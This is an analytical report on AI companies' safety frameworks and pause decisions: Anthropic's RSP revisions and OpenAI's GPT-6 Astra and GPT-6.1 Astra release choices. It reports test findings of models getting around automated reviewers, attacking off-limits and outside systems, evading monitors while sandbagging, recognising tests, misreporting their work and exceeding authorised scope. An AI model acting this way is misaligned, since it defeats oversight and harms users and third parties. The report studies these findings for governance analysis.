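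A company also needs time to act on what testers find. METR gave its preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before the launch. Its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 date from nearly seven weeks before the November 2026 release, which left plenty of time to change course, but METR had tested an early version. Earlier testing gives a company more time to stop a release, but the version tested is less like the one customers will get.

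Testers can't insist on either, because companies grant access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers therefore have to stay on the companies' good side. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the UK institute would not get the two companies' new models to test. OpenAI said that month that it would let outside groups assess models during training, but *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the company named no partner and set no terms.

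Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. It calls for outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about.

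## Anthropic's promise to pause, made in 2023 and withdrawn in 2026

OpenAI's leaders settled on a fallback plan for GPT-4o only weeks before its launch. Anthropic had tried to decide much further in advance when it would stop. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework of its kind, in which it promised to pause work on more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. By March 2026 eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, but Anthropic had withdrawn the promise.

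### The promise and its exception

The policy defined levels of dangerous ability, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and listed the safeguards that a model at each level would need. If a model was going to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and release until they were. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, quotes Anthropic's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

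Like the rule in Pfizer's trial, Anthropic's promise set in advance the condition for stopping, but the company's own staff judged whether a model had met it and whether the safeguards were good enough.

The promise also had an exception, in a footnote. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. The October 2024 version made the exception much wider, saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would also press the US government to act.

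From then on the promise depended on what rivals did. Many people still read it as unconditional, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

### Changes before 2026

The 2024 version kept the promise but made it harder for an outsider to check. Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with a requirement that staff argue, from whatever evidence they had, that a model was far enough from each threshold. It had to assess its models every six months instead of every three. A model's ability to copy itself and operate without human help, which would previously have triggered stronger safeguards, would now only prompt further testing.

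In the policy history on its website, Anthropic (2026) admits to several lapses in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area did not design its tests to provide the sixfold safety margin the policy called for. The lapses were small, and Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk, but it responded to some of them by relaxing the requirement it had missed.

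In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025 it decided that its ASL-3 security standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of outside users. Anthropic also made the policy stricter in places by adding thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research and for models that could help a state's weapons program.

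### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, was a complete rewrite that removed the promise to pause. It specified safeguards only for the next level of ability, while earlier versions had covered two levels, and it dropped the nearer of two thresholds for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did.

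Four things took the place of the old promise:

- Recommendations for the whole industry. For each threshold, Anthropic describes what every developer should be able to show. A company whose models can automate AI research, for example, should have security roughly equal to RAND Security Level 4, a standard for preventing theft by hostile states. Anthropic had previously presented some of these measures as its own commitments, but now it won't commit to them alone.
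- A Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but does not treat them as binding.
- Risk Reports every three to six months. These cover released models and some that only employees use, and must explain why Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks.
- Outside review. Anthropic must obtain it only if a report covers a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and leaves out important information. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company.

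If Anthropic decides that risk across the industry is high but goes ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the policy also requires it to compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing and list what it has done to warn the public. Its board and its trust must approve the report, which the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy would otherwise approve.

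Two of the replacements have already produced results. One roadmap goal was to find ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays for finding them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal in October, almost three months early. But the company both set the goal and judged whether it had met it, a weakness Williams and Freund had pointed out in the spring.

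METR's outside review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on a private version of the August report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, and METR could disclose that information had been removed.

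### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Appendix A of version 3.0 contains what remains of the old commitment, and Anthropic's promises there depend on what its competitors are doing. In the appendix's table, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
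| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic will rarely have to delay. One of its promises to delay requires clear evidence that nobody will soon catch up. Anthropic could seldom have that evidence, because leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart," as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026. The other promise requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, yet that is the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for when it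 rewrote the policy.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company can still pause in other situations and "would strongly consider" doing so. The trust can now request an outside review and must approve the choice of reviewers. However, Anthropic must show the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, whereas version 3.0 promised it to all staff with regular clearance.

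The threshold for automating AI research changed the most. In February, a model would cross it by compressing two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. By July, Anthropic would also consider it crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It had also redefined the test for faster progress, which now compares the pace Anthropic observes or expects with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI.

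In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would give an 81-fold gain, so progress has doubled when an 81-fold gain takes one year. If AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, the pace hasn't doubled and the threshold isn't met, however much AI contributes. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define, which is awkward because the policy's remaining promises to delay depend on it.

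### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic mainly argued that catastrophic risk depends on all developers together. It said that if one company paused and the others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

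The strength of this argument depends partly on where the customers go. Suppose two companies each serve half of all users. If everyone used the careful company's model, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be 1%, and if everyone used the rival's model, it would be 3%. With users split evenly, the chance is about 2%. If the careful company withdraws its model and all its users switch to the rival's, the chance rises to 3%. If only a tenth of them switch and the rest use neither, it falls to 1.65%. In this example, withdrawing lowers the risk if fewer than a third of the users switch.

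When a company only delays its next model, its customers can keep using the current one, so the argument is weaker against a short delay than against a long withdrawal. But the example leaves out Anthropic's other worry, that it would lose its place among the leading AI developers.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, said the other reason was that the old rule created pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. A rule that requires stopping can make the evidence worse if the people who assess it also bear the losses from stopping.

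In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a halt to AI development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable," mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and because the technology has great benefits. He does want the industry to slow down together. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in August 2026 calling for the ability to control the pace of development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

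### What the critics say

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favorably. They mainly worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, doing so would have embarrassed the company and perhaps brought in regulators. A pause would also have been a costly signal that the danger was real, which might have pushed others to act together. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high but defends the release would have much less effect.

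They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They argue that if the problem is that no company can realistically stop alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. It could also have made more promises of its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before it releases a model above a certain level of ability.

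Critics can also draw an argument from Amodei's essay. He writes that Anthropic's good practices spread because recruits and customers reward them, and competitors then copy them. If that is true of security and testing, it might also have been true of a pause. Anthropic can reply that a competitor loses far more by copying a pause than by copying a filter, but then the practices that spread by example will tend to be those that competitors lose little by adopting.

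On balance, Williams and Freund prefer the new policy. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the exception meant it didn't have to. Keeping the promise and then using the exception would have encouraged the company to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. They value the Risk Reports because no other leading developer explains its reasons for going ahead in a structured way, particularly for models that only its own staff use.

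Others are less forgiving. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with some costly stands and a fairly strong safety culture, but thinks that culture is inadequate. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, and that a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. But much of this later criticism concerns Anthropic's use of AI to build better AI rather than the withdrawn promise.

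### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in 2025, allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The exception is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 footnote in one way, because the rival must have released the model, while Anthropic could have acted on a forecast.

More importantly, the two companies start from different defaults. OpenAI keeps a strict requirement that it may relax, so anyone who wants weaker safeguards has to point to something a rival did. Anthropic used to work the same way. It now starts from its existing safeguards and promises to add stronger ones if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead, so someone inside the company who wants a delay has to produce the evidence about rivals. When the evidence is poor, the side that needs it will often lose, as happened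 with the testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update.

Both arrangements let one careless company affect the others. If OpenAI relaxes a requirement because of a rival's release, a third developer with a similar clause could cite OpenAI's release as a reason to relax its own.

### Too expensive, or a bad rule?

Anthropic may plausibly have withdrawn the promise because it was easy to make in 2023 and later became hard to keep, or because it was a poor rule and replacing it was sensible.

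Keeping the promise became more expensive as Anthropic grew. Its stock market debut in November 2026 brought in $81 billion, on top of the $141 billion it had already raised (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). But the main losses from a pause are future revenue and the company's lead, not sunk costs. A large cash reserve also makes a pause easier to survive, even though the investors who supplied the money were paying for growth.

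On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the nearer threshold for automating AI research, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult." The rewrite then removed that threshold. The immediate obligation Anthropic escaped was fairly light, although the timing looks suspicious at first. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to write a detailed case that it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own, and it was already publishing reports on much the same subject.

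Version 3.0 kept the more distant threshold, which mattered more, but dropped the commitments attached to it. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced in a securities filing of November 10 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. The safety report on its newest model, dated a day earlier, had found that the model itself probably did not meet it. Under the old policy, Anthropic would probably have had to stop unless its security was strong enough to resist a hostile state. It had withdrawn the promise to pause less than nine months before the filing.

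After Anthropic withdrew the promise, it admitted that it had crossed a threshold. That timing is the best evidence that the company dropped the promise because it was too burdensome to keep, but it also fits Karnofsky's earlier warning that the old rule discouraged such admissions. Anthropic may also have had other reasons to admit it. The admission was in a document for investors, who could sue over a risk the company had hidden, and METR had published its doubts five days earlier.

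Later that month Anthropic did delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. No published rule required it either. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for a race this close.

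The delay slowed Anthropic's model development. Nolan reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in previous months. It also planned to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to help develop the next, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. But smaller-scale research continued and would make up part of the lost time, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report.

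Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's price is weak evidence of investors' views, and Anthropic had already completed its share sale, so a fall would not have reduced the $81 billion. Even so, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that any delay lowers a company's share price.

This episode is evidence that Anthropic could still stop some work after it dropped the promise. It is weaker evidence about finished models, because Anthropic delayed a training run that it hadn't yet started or spent the money for. Accounts differ on whether it also held back finished models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused general releases of new advanced models, and Lotz lists pausing launches among its voluntary steps, but the passage StanislavKrym quotes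 concerns only training.

Anthropic's internal records could better show which of the two accounts is right. If staff concluded in 2025 that a model had crossed a threshold and managers overruled them, the old rule was distorting judgment just as Karnofsky described. If Anthropic began drafting the new policy only after learning what the next level of security would cost, expense seems the likelier cause. The public could learn the most from a case in which Anthropic has finished a model, a careless rival is a few weeks behind, and Anthropic judges the danger too high in its own Risk Report. The 2026 policy lets the company decide whether to hold that model back, whereas the 2023 policy, without its exception, would have required it to.

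## GPT-6 Astra: delayed, then released within four weeks

Anthropic's November delay concerned a model it hadn't yet trained. Three months earlier, OpenAI had slowed work on an existing model it planned to sell. On August 7, 2026, the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its safety framework. On August 28 it restarted a large training run it had been holding back. On September 1 it announced that Astra had reached that level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. On September 3 it released the model, 27 days after the first announcement.

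OpenAI therefore had a nearly finished model and a test result that triggered its published rule about when to stop. It hasn't said what Astra cost to train, but estimates for other recent models suggest at least several hundred million dollars.

### The break-in that came first

The slowdown began after the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed in July, but before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), Astra was not involved in the break-in.

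OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that the company then stopped running its leading models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. The company reopened a limited, more secure route fairly quickly and reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, including some of Astra's training. It held its largest planned run for longer, but that run was for future versions of Astra, so the hold delayed those versions more than the current release.

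Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security."

Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. Its internal research systems evidently had weaker safeguards. The company had focused its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest and left some training and testing unmonitored.

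The two-week pause shows that OpenAI could stop work at short notice. But its models had just broken into another company, which would have been reason to pause even without a safety framework, so OpenAI's actions after August 7 are a better test of the framework.

### What the framework required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

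A High model needs strong safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. The framework has a written standard for High safeguards, but for Critical ones it only requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified a standard. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but the 2025 version was still in force when Astra did.

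The Safety Advisory Group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay while the government was still working out how to review new models before release.

OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements. It could defend this by pointing out that on August 7 it had found only that Astra might be Critical. By the time it formally classified the model, it had also judged the safeguards sufficient, so on this reading the instruction to halt never quite applied. That reading is generous, because the framework also requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI expects to become Critical. The company restarted its large training run four days before the formal classification.

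### The safeguards and what they cost

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that a malicious user could direct the model to attack someone, or that the model could do so unprompted. The company added four main kinds of protection.

- Refusals. On a set of requests designed to trick a model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5%, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model. OpenAI's software had written these requests to defeat older models, which flatters Astra somewhat. Accounts that look risky get a stricter version.
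- Isolation. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra and separated risky research work from the internet, so that a single breach shouldn't open the rest of its systems.
- Monitoring. Software checks the model's reasoning and actions. Inside the company, staff who receive an urgent alert are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A similar system for customers can pause or end a conversation, but it works alongside the model, so Astra may do harm before the system reacts.
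- Restricted access. OpenAI limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to extend them to vetted defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

Astra completed 2.4% of a set of requests to write code demonstrating a security flaw under its ordinary safeguards, and 92% with restricted Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI could therefore sell the model widely while withholding much of what made it dangerous, as long as the ordinary safeguards held. Four outside firms with more access than customers have tried to get around those safeguards and found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

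OpenAI wrote that the new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research," but gave no dollar figure. Its most specific disclosure was that internal monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run a model. It called the computing needed for the customer version "significant."

Suppose monitoring customers also adds 20% to computing costs. In the earlier invented example, a model earns $150 million a month after $60 million in computing costs. Monitoring would cost $12 million a month, or 8% of the margin. A 27-day delay would cost about $135 million, roughly as much as eleven months of monitoring. A company that expects to sell a model for a year might consider the two expenses similar, though only the delay gives rivals a chance to get ahead.

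Computing for safety tests can cost far less than training. According to its system card, OpenAI used 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips for one part of its automated search for ways around the safeguards. Even at $2 an hour, the rate Epoch AI used for the faster H100, that would cost $400,000, less than a thousandth of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. The $400,000 excludes the models that ran the attacks and all human work, but it suggests that a developer is more likely to run short of time and skilled people than of money for tests.

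### Evidence that Astra behaved better

OpenAI tested whether Astra respected limits on what it was allowed to do. These results come from its system card.

| What the test counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get around an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Attempts to find another way after a warning or a denial of access | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks on an off-limits system during extremely hard hacking tasks | 55% | 0% |
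| Harmful outcomes in simulated office work, such as leaks or unauthorized purchases | 8% | 3% |
| Serious warnings across 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The first two tests are fairly good evidence because OpenAI wrote them after it finished training Astra, so the model can't have been trained on them. OpenAI designed the third after the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model would do something similar.

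Some of the drop in the last row may come from misbehavior that the monitoring software missed. The software judged those cases largely from the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's did. The first four rows are counts of what the models did, so they don't have this problem.

The drop in serious warnings may reflect Astra's awareness that it was being tested. Apollo Research found that Astra wrote about being tested in 41% of its samples at one setting, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior weren't substantial evidence either way, given this awareness and the three days it had. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. The drop in serious warnings remained after OpenAI excluded those cases, but the company couldn't exclude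 cases in which a model recognized a test without writing it down.

Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's account of these limits. It warned that finding no failures in its tests does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

### Evidence that Astra was harder to watch

Written reasoning lets people see why a model acted, which can help them tell whether a mistake was deliberate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra often wrote shorter reasoning and left out the evidence a monitor needed. It was also much better at controlling what it wrote, and it sometimes avoided detection when testers told it to.

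OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal long, complicated reasoning, and monitors that saw its actions as well as its reasoning usually did much better than monitors that saw only its reasoning. But the monitors did poorly when testers told Astra to underperform on purpose. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model doing this secretly. This matters for any safety framework because capability thresholds can work only if the tests measure what a model can really do.

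The most worrying result came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be open by accident. Astra sometimes attacked software projects outside the exercise, which would have meant attacking real developers if the simulation had been real. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. It often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after getting only automated replies.

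On September 28, AISI reported that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's test, in which Sol attacked the off-limits system more than half the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI's targets were two services planted inside the exercise, while AISI's were simulated projects belonging to outsiders. Astra may have learned not to attack testing equipment without learning not to attack other people's software, but neither test can confirm that. Astra also often considered that AISI's exercise might not be real, and AISI couldn't tell how much this affected its behavior.

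Together, the results suggest that Astra usually followed restrictions better than Sol, especially explicit ones, but that OpenAI had become less able to notice when it didn't. OpenAI accepted this loss of oversight because Astra had behaved better in tests. That is reasonable if the tests are sound, but they are less reliable when a model knows it is being tested.

### Pressures around the decision

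OpenAI had commercial reasons not to wait. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), the company was organizing its products around Astra and two others, while Anthropic's reported annualized revenue had passed $65 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was relying on income from AI that defends computer networks, and that its new head of revenue, Dali Rajic, would focus on selling it. The hacking abilities that had delayed Astra were therefore also part of what OpenAI wanted to sell.

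OpenAI was also approaching a stock market listing and losing senior people. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the heads of safety and ethics among those who left, though some reportedly saw the exits as an overdue removal of underperformers. Fortune (2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left before the Hugging Face break-in was disclosed, so the August decision can't have caused his departure.

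Accounts also conflict about whether OpenAI disbanded the team that tests models for catastrophic risk. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) drew on a Financial Times report that OpenAI had assigned the team's work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders in these areas reported to a new head of safety, Saachi Jain. At minimum, the company was changing who was responsible for the tests in the same month that it faced its most serious result.

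| Date | OpenAI's decision | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| July | Pauses some research and training after the break-in | Altman's deputy, Fidji Simo, leaves |
| August 7 | Says it can't rule out the Critical level; pauses Astra work that fails new security rules | The government is still designing its review process |
| August 18 | Reports the two-week pause; keeps its largest run on hold | OpenAI is rewriting its framework and denies disbanding the testing team |
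| August 28 | Restarts the large run | Anthropic leads in reported revenue growth |
| September 1 | Calls Astra Critical and the safeguards sufficient | Anthropic's Claude 5.1 models appear at about this time |
| September 3 | Releases Astra, with its strongest hacking abilities restricted | A stock market listing is still expected |

The only evidence that Anthropic's launch influenced Astra's release is that the two fell close together. METR's report on one of Anthropic's new models is dated September 1, and three days later Patience (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, compared Astra with another of them. The timing fits a race, but OpenAI had already restarted training by then. In the GPT-4o case, by contrast, employees described a launch date that managers refused to move.

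### The case that the framework worked

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the night of August 6, 2026, and published it the next day. It slowed down and stopped some work because it couldn't rule out the danger. When some testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, by contrast, managers expected them to supply evidence.

The company also declared the threshold crossed when it had some room to argue otherwise. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra broke into a widely used, well-protected browser without guidance from the experts supervising it, taking 41 hours in all to succeed against the official version. But Irregular, an outside firm, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. Karnofsky had warned that rules like this encourage developers to deny that their models are dangerous, but OpenAI did not do so here.

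OpenAI then accepted ongoing monitoring, restrictions on a product it wanted to sell, and safety checks that would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It also published the evidence that Astra was harder to monitor, along with AISI's findings and Apollo's caution. Managers concerned only with the launch would have had little reason to publicize any of this.

However, OpenAI's admission hurt the company less than it might have, because OpenAI classified Astra as Critical only when it was ready to release the model. A classification that led to months without a launch would be a harder test of the framework.

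### The case that the launch shaped the judgment

At the start of the delay, OpenAI told Axios that it would eventually release Astra. That is a sensible expectation for a company that thinks it can fix the problem, but it also means that nobody outside OpenAI saw a decision in which the company might have kept Astra off the market.

The framework gave OpenAI a reason to slow down but no clear test for starting again. On September 1 the company described what its safeguards had to achieve but didn't publish the scores they had to reach. Its advisers may have had those figures, since under the framework, staff are supposed to set a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard. Outsiders could see that the results had improved, but not whether they were good enough. If the people judging that also want to launch, their wish to do so can do the most damage when the standard is undefined.

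Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewrite was in progress. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach broader than its existing framework, then used that framework two weeks later to approve Astra's release. An innocent explanation is that rewriting a policy takes time and OpenAI had already tightened its practices beyond the old text. But if OpenAI had finished the new policy first, it would have had to define the Critical standard before deciding whether Astra met it.

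The testing schedule supports the same conclusion. When OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient, it was still running a new round of attacks on them. Its searches found some new ways to get the model's help with hacking, and it added fixes that it was still testing after the launch. The company also promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model behaves well. It did not publish the limit, so nobody outside the company can check this stop rule.

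On balance, the first explanation fits the slowdown better and the second fits the approval. The break-in and the framework together made OpenAI delay work that it had strong reasons to continue, which counts against the idea that a finished model can't be held back. The evidence doesn't establish that the launch date determined the verdict on the safeguards, but the framework did little to prevent that. Training costs barely appear in either account. OpenAI later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its launch, so releasing GPT-6 Astra did not commit the company to releasing every later model.

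### Which technical limits were real

Some of the delay was unavoidable. OpenAI could not responsibly run a model with Astra's abilities on its training and testing systems until it had rebuilt them, however much it wanted to continue. On September 1, it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

OpenAI also couldn't simply repair Astra's reasoning, because it doesn't know why the model became better at controlling what it writes. It is fairly confident that it didn't directly train the model to do so. More weeks of the same tests might not have revealed the cause. No developer can promise that determined users will never get around a model's refusals, and OpenAI expects some ways of doing so to exist for any model of this kind.

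These limits affected how safe OpenAI could make Astra, but the company could still have waited. The weights were on its own servers, GPT-5.6 Sol could have remained its leading product, and OpenAI could have given the restricted version to a few defenders before anyone else got the model.

The schedule limited some of the evidence. AISI said its limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis, and it did not complete its tests of how easily monitors could follow Astra through longer tasks. Apollo had only three days. OpenAI had AISI's main findings when it launched the model, but AISI published its comparison with earlier models 25 days after that. A second delay as long as the first would have let OpenAI consider that comparison, and perhaps the unfinished tests, before it sold the model.

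## GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld shortly before launch

On September 28, 2026, 25 days after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Zeff (2026), who broke the news in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

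Among the release decisions of 2024 to 2026, OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence against the claim that companies can't stop a finished model. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at completing difficult tasks without human help. OpenAI withheld it only days or weeks before launch, while heading for a stock market listing. It cited the model's behavior rather than a capability threshold in its safety framework.

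### What the tests found

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, in that it didn't always tell users accurately what it had and hadn't done. She said it also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization," meaning that it went ahead without asking the user's permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

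These faults are worse together. Suppose a user asks the model to tidy a customer database, and it deletes records it had no permission to touch. The user can restore them from a backup if the model reports the deletion, but has no reason to check if it reports only that the database is tidy.

The overstepping may also be hard to separate from the persistence that made the model attractive. Beaumont (2026) reports in the Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. A model that keeps looking for ways around an obstacle will finish more tasks, but sometimes in ways the user would have refused.

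In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI presented that model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would have undone some of that improvement less than four weeks after OpenAI publicized it.

### The week around the decision

OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. According to Beaumont, the company had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. It said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." This was its second pause in about two months. OpenAI had restarted its large training run on August 28, after the summer's break-in and the delay to GPT-6 Astra.

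If the pause covered post-training, OpenAI couldn't correct GPT-6.1 Astra's behavior and had to either release the model as it was or withhold it.

On September 29, Altman was due to open OpenAI's annual developer conference in San Francisco, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, was expected at a White House meeting between AI executives and President Trump. In 2024, a similarly fixed event had led OpenAI's leaders to refuse extra testing time for GPT-4o. On the eve of the conference, AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that it was still unclear whether OpenAI would announce a new version of Astra there.

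OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, that day, according to the Chinese technology article *GPT-6.1 Terra发布，评论区：拉完了* from TMTPost. In the change log of its GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI (2026) also added a section that day on "dots," always-on agents that ran on GPT-6 Astra. An agent that runs constantly has many chances to exceed its instructions, so the older model was probably the better choice for this product even if the newer one could do more.

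### Scrapped or delayed

Zeff wrote that OpenAI was "scrapping" the release and would work on the safety of future, more capable models instead. Beaumont wrote that it was "delaying" the release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had chosen not to release the model. Jain's statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" is consistent with all three accounts.

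How much OpenAI gave up depends on whether it delayed the model or abandoned it. A company keeps most of the value of training a model if it only delays the release, but if it abandons the model, it has to earn the money back from something else.

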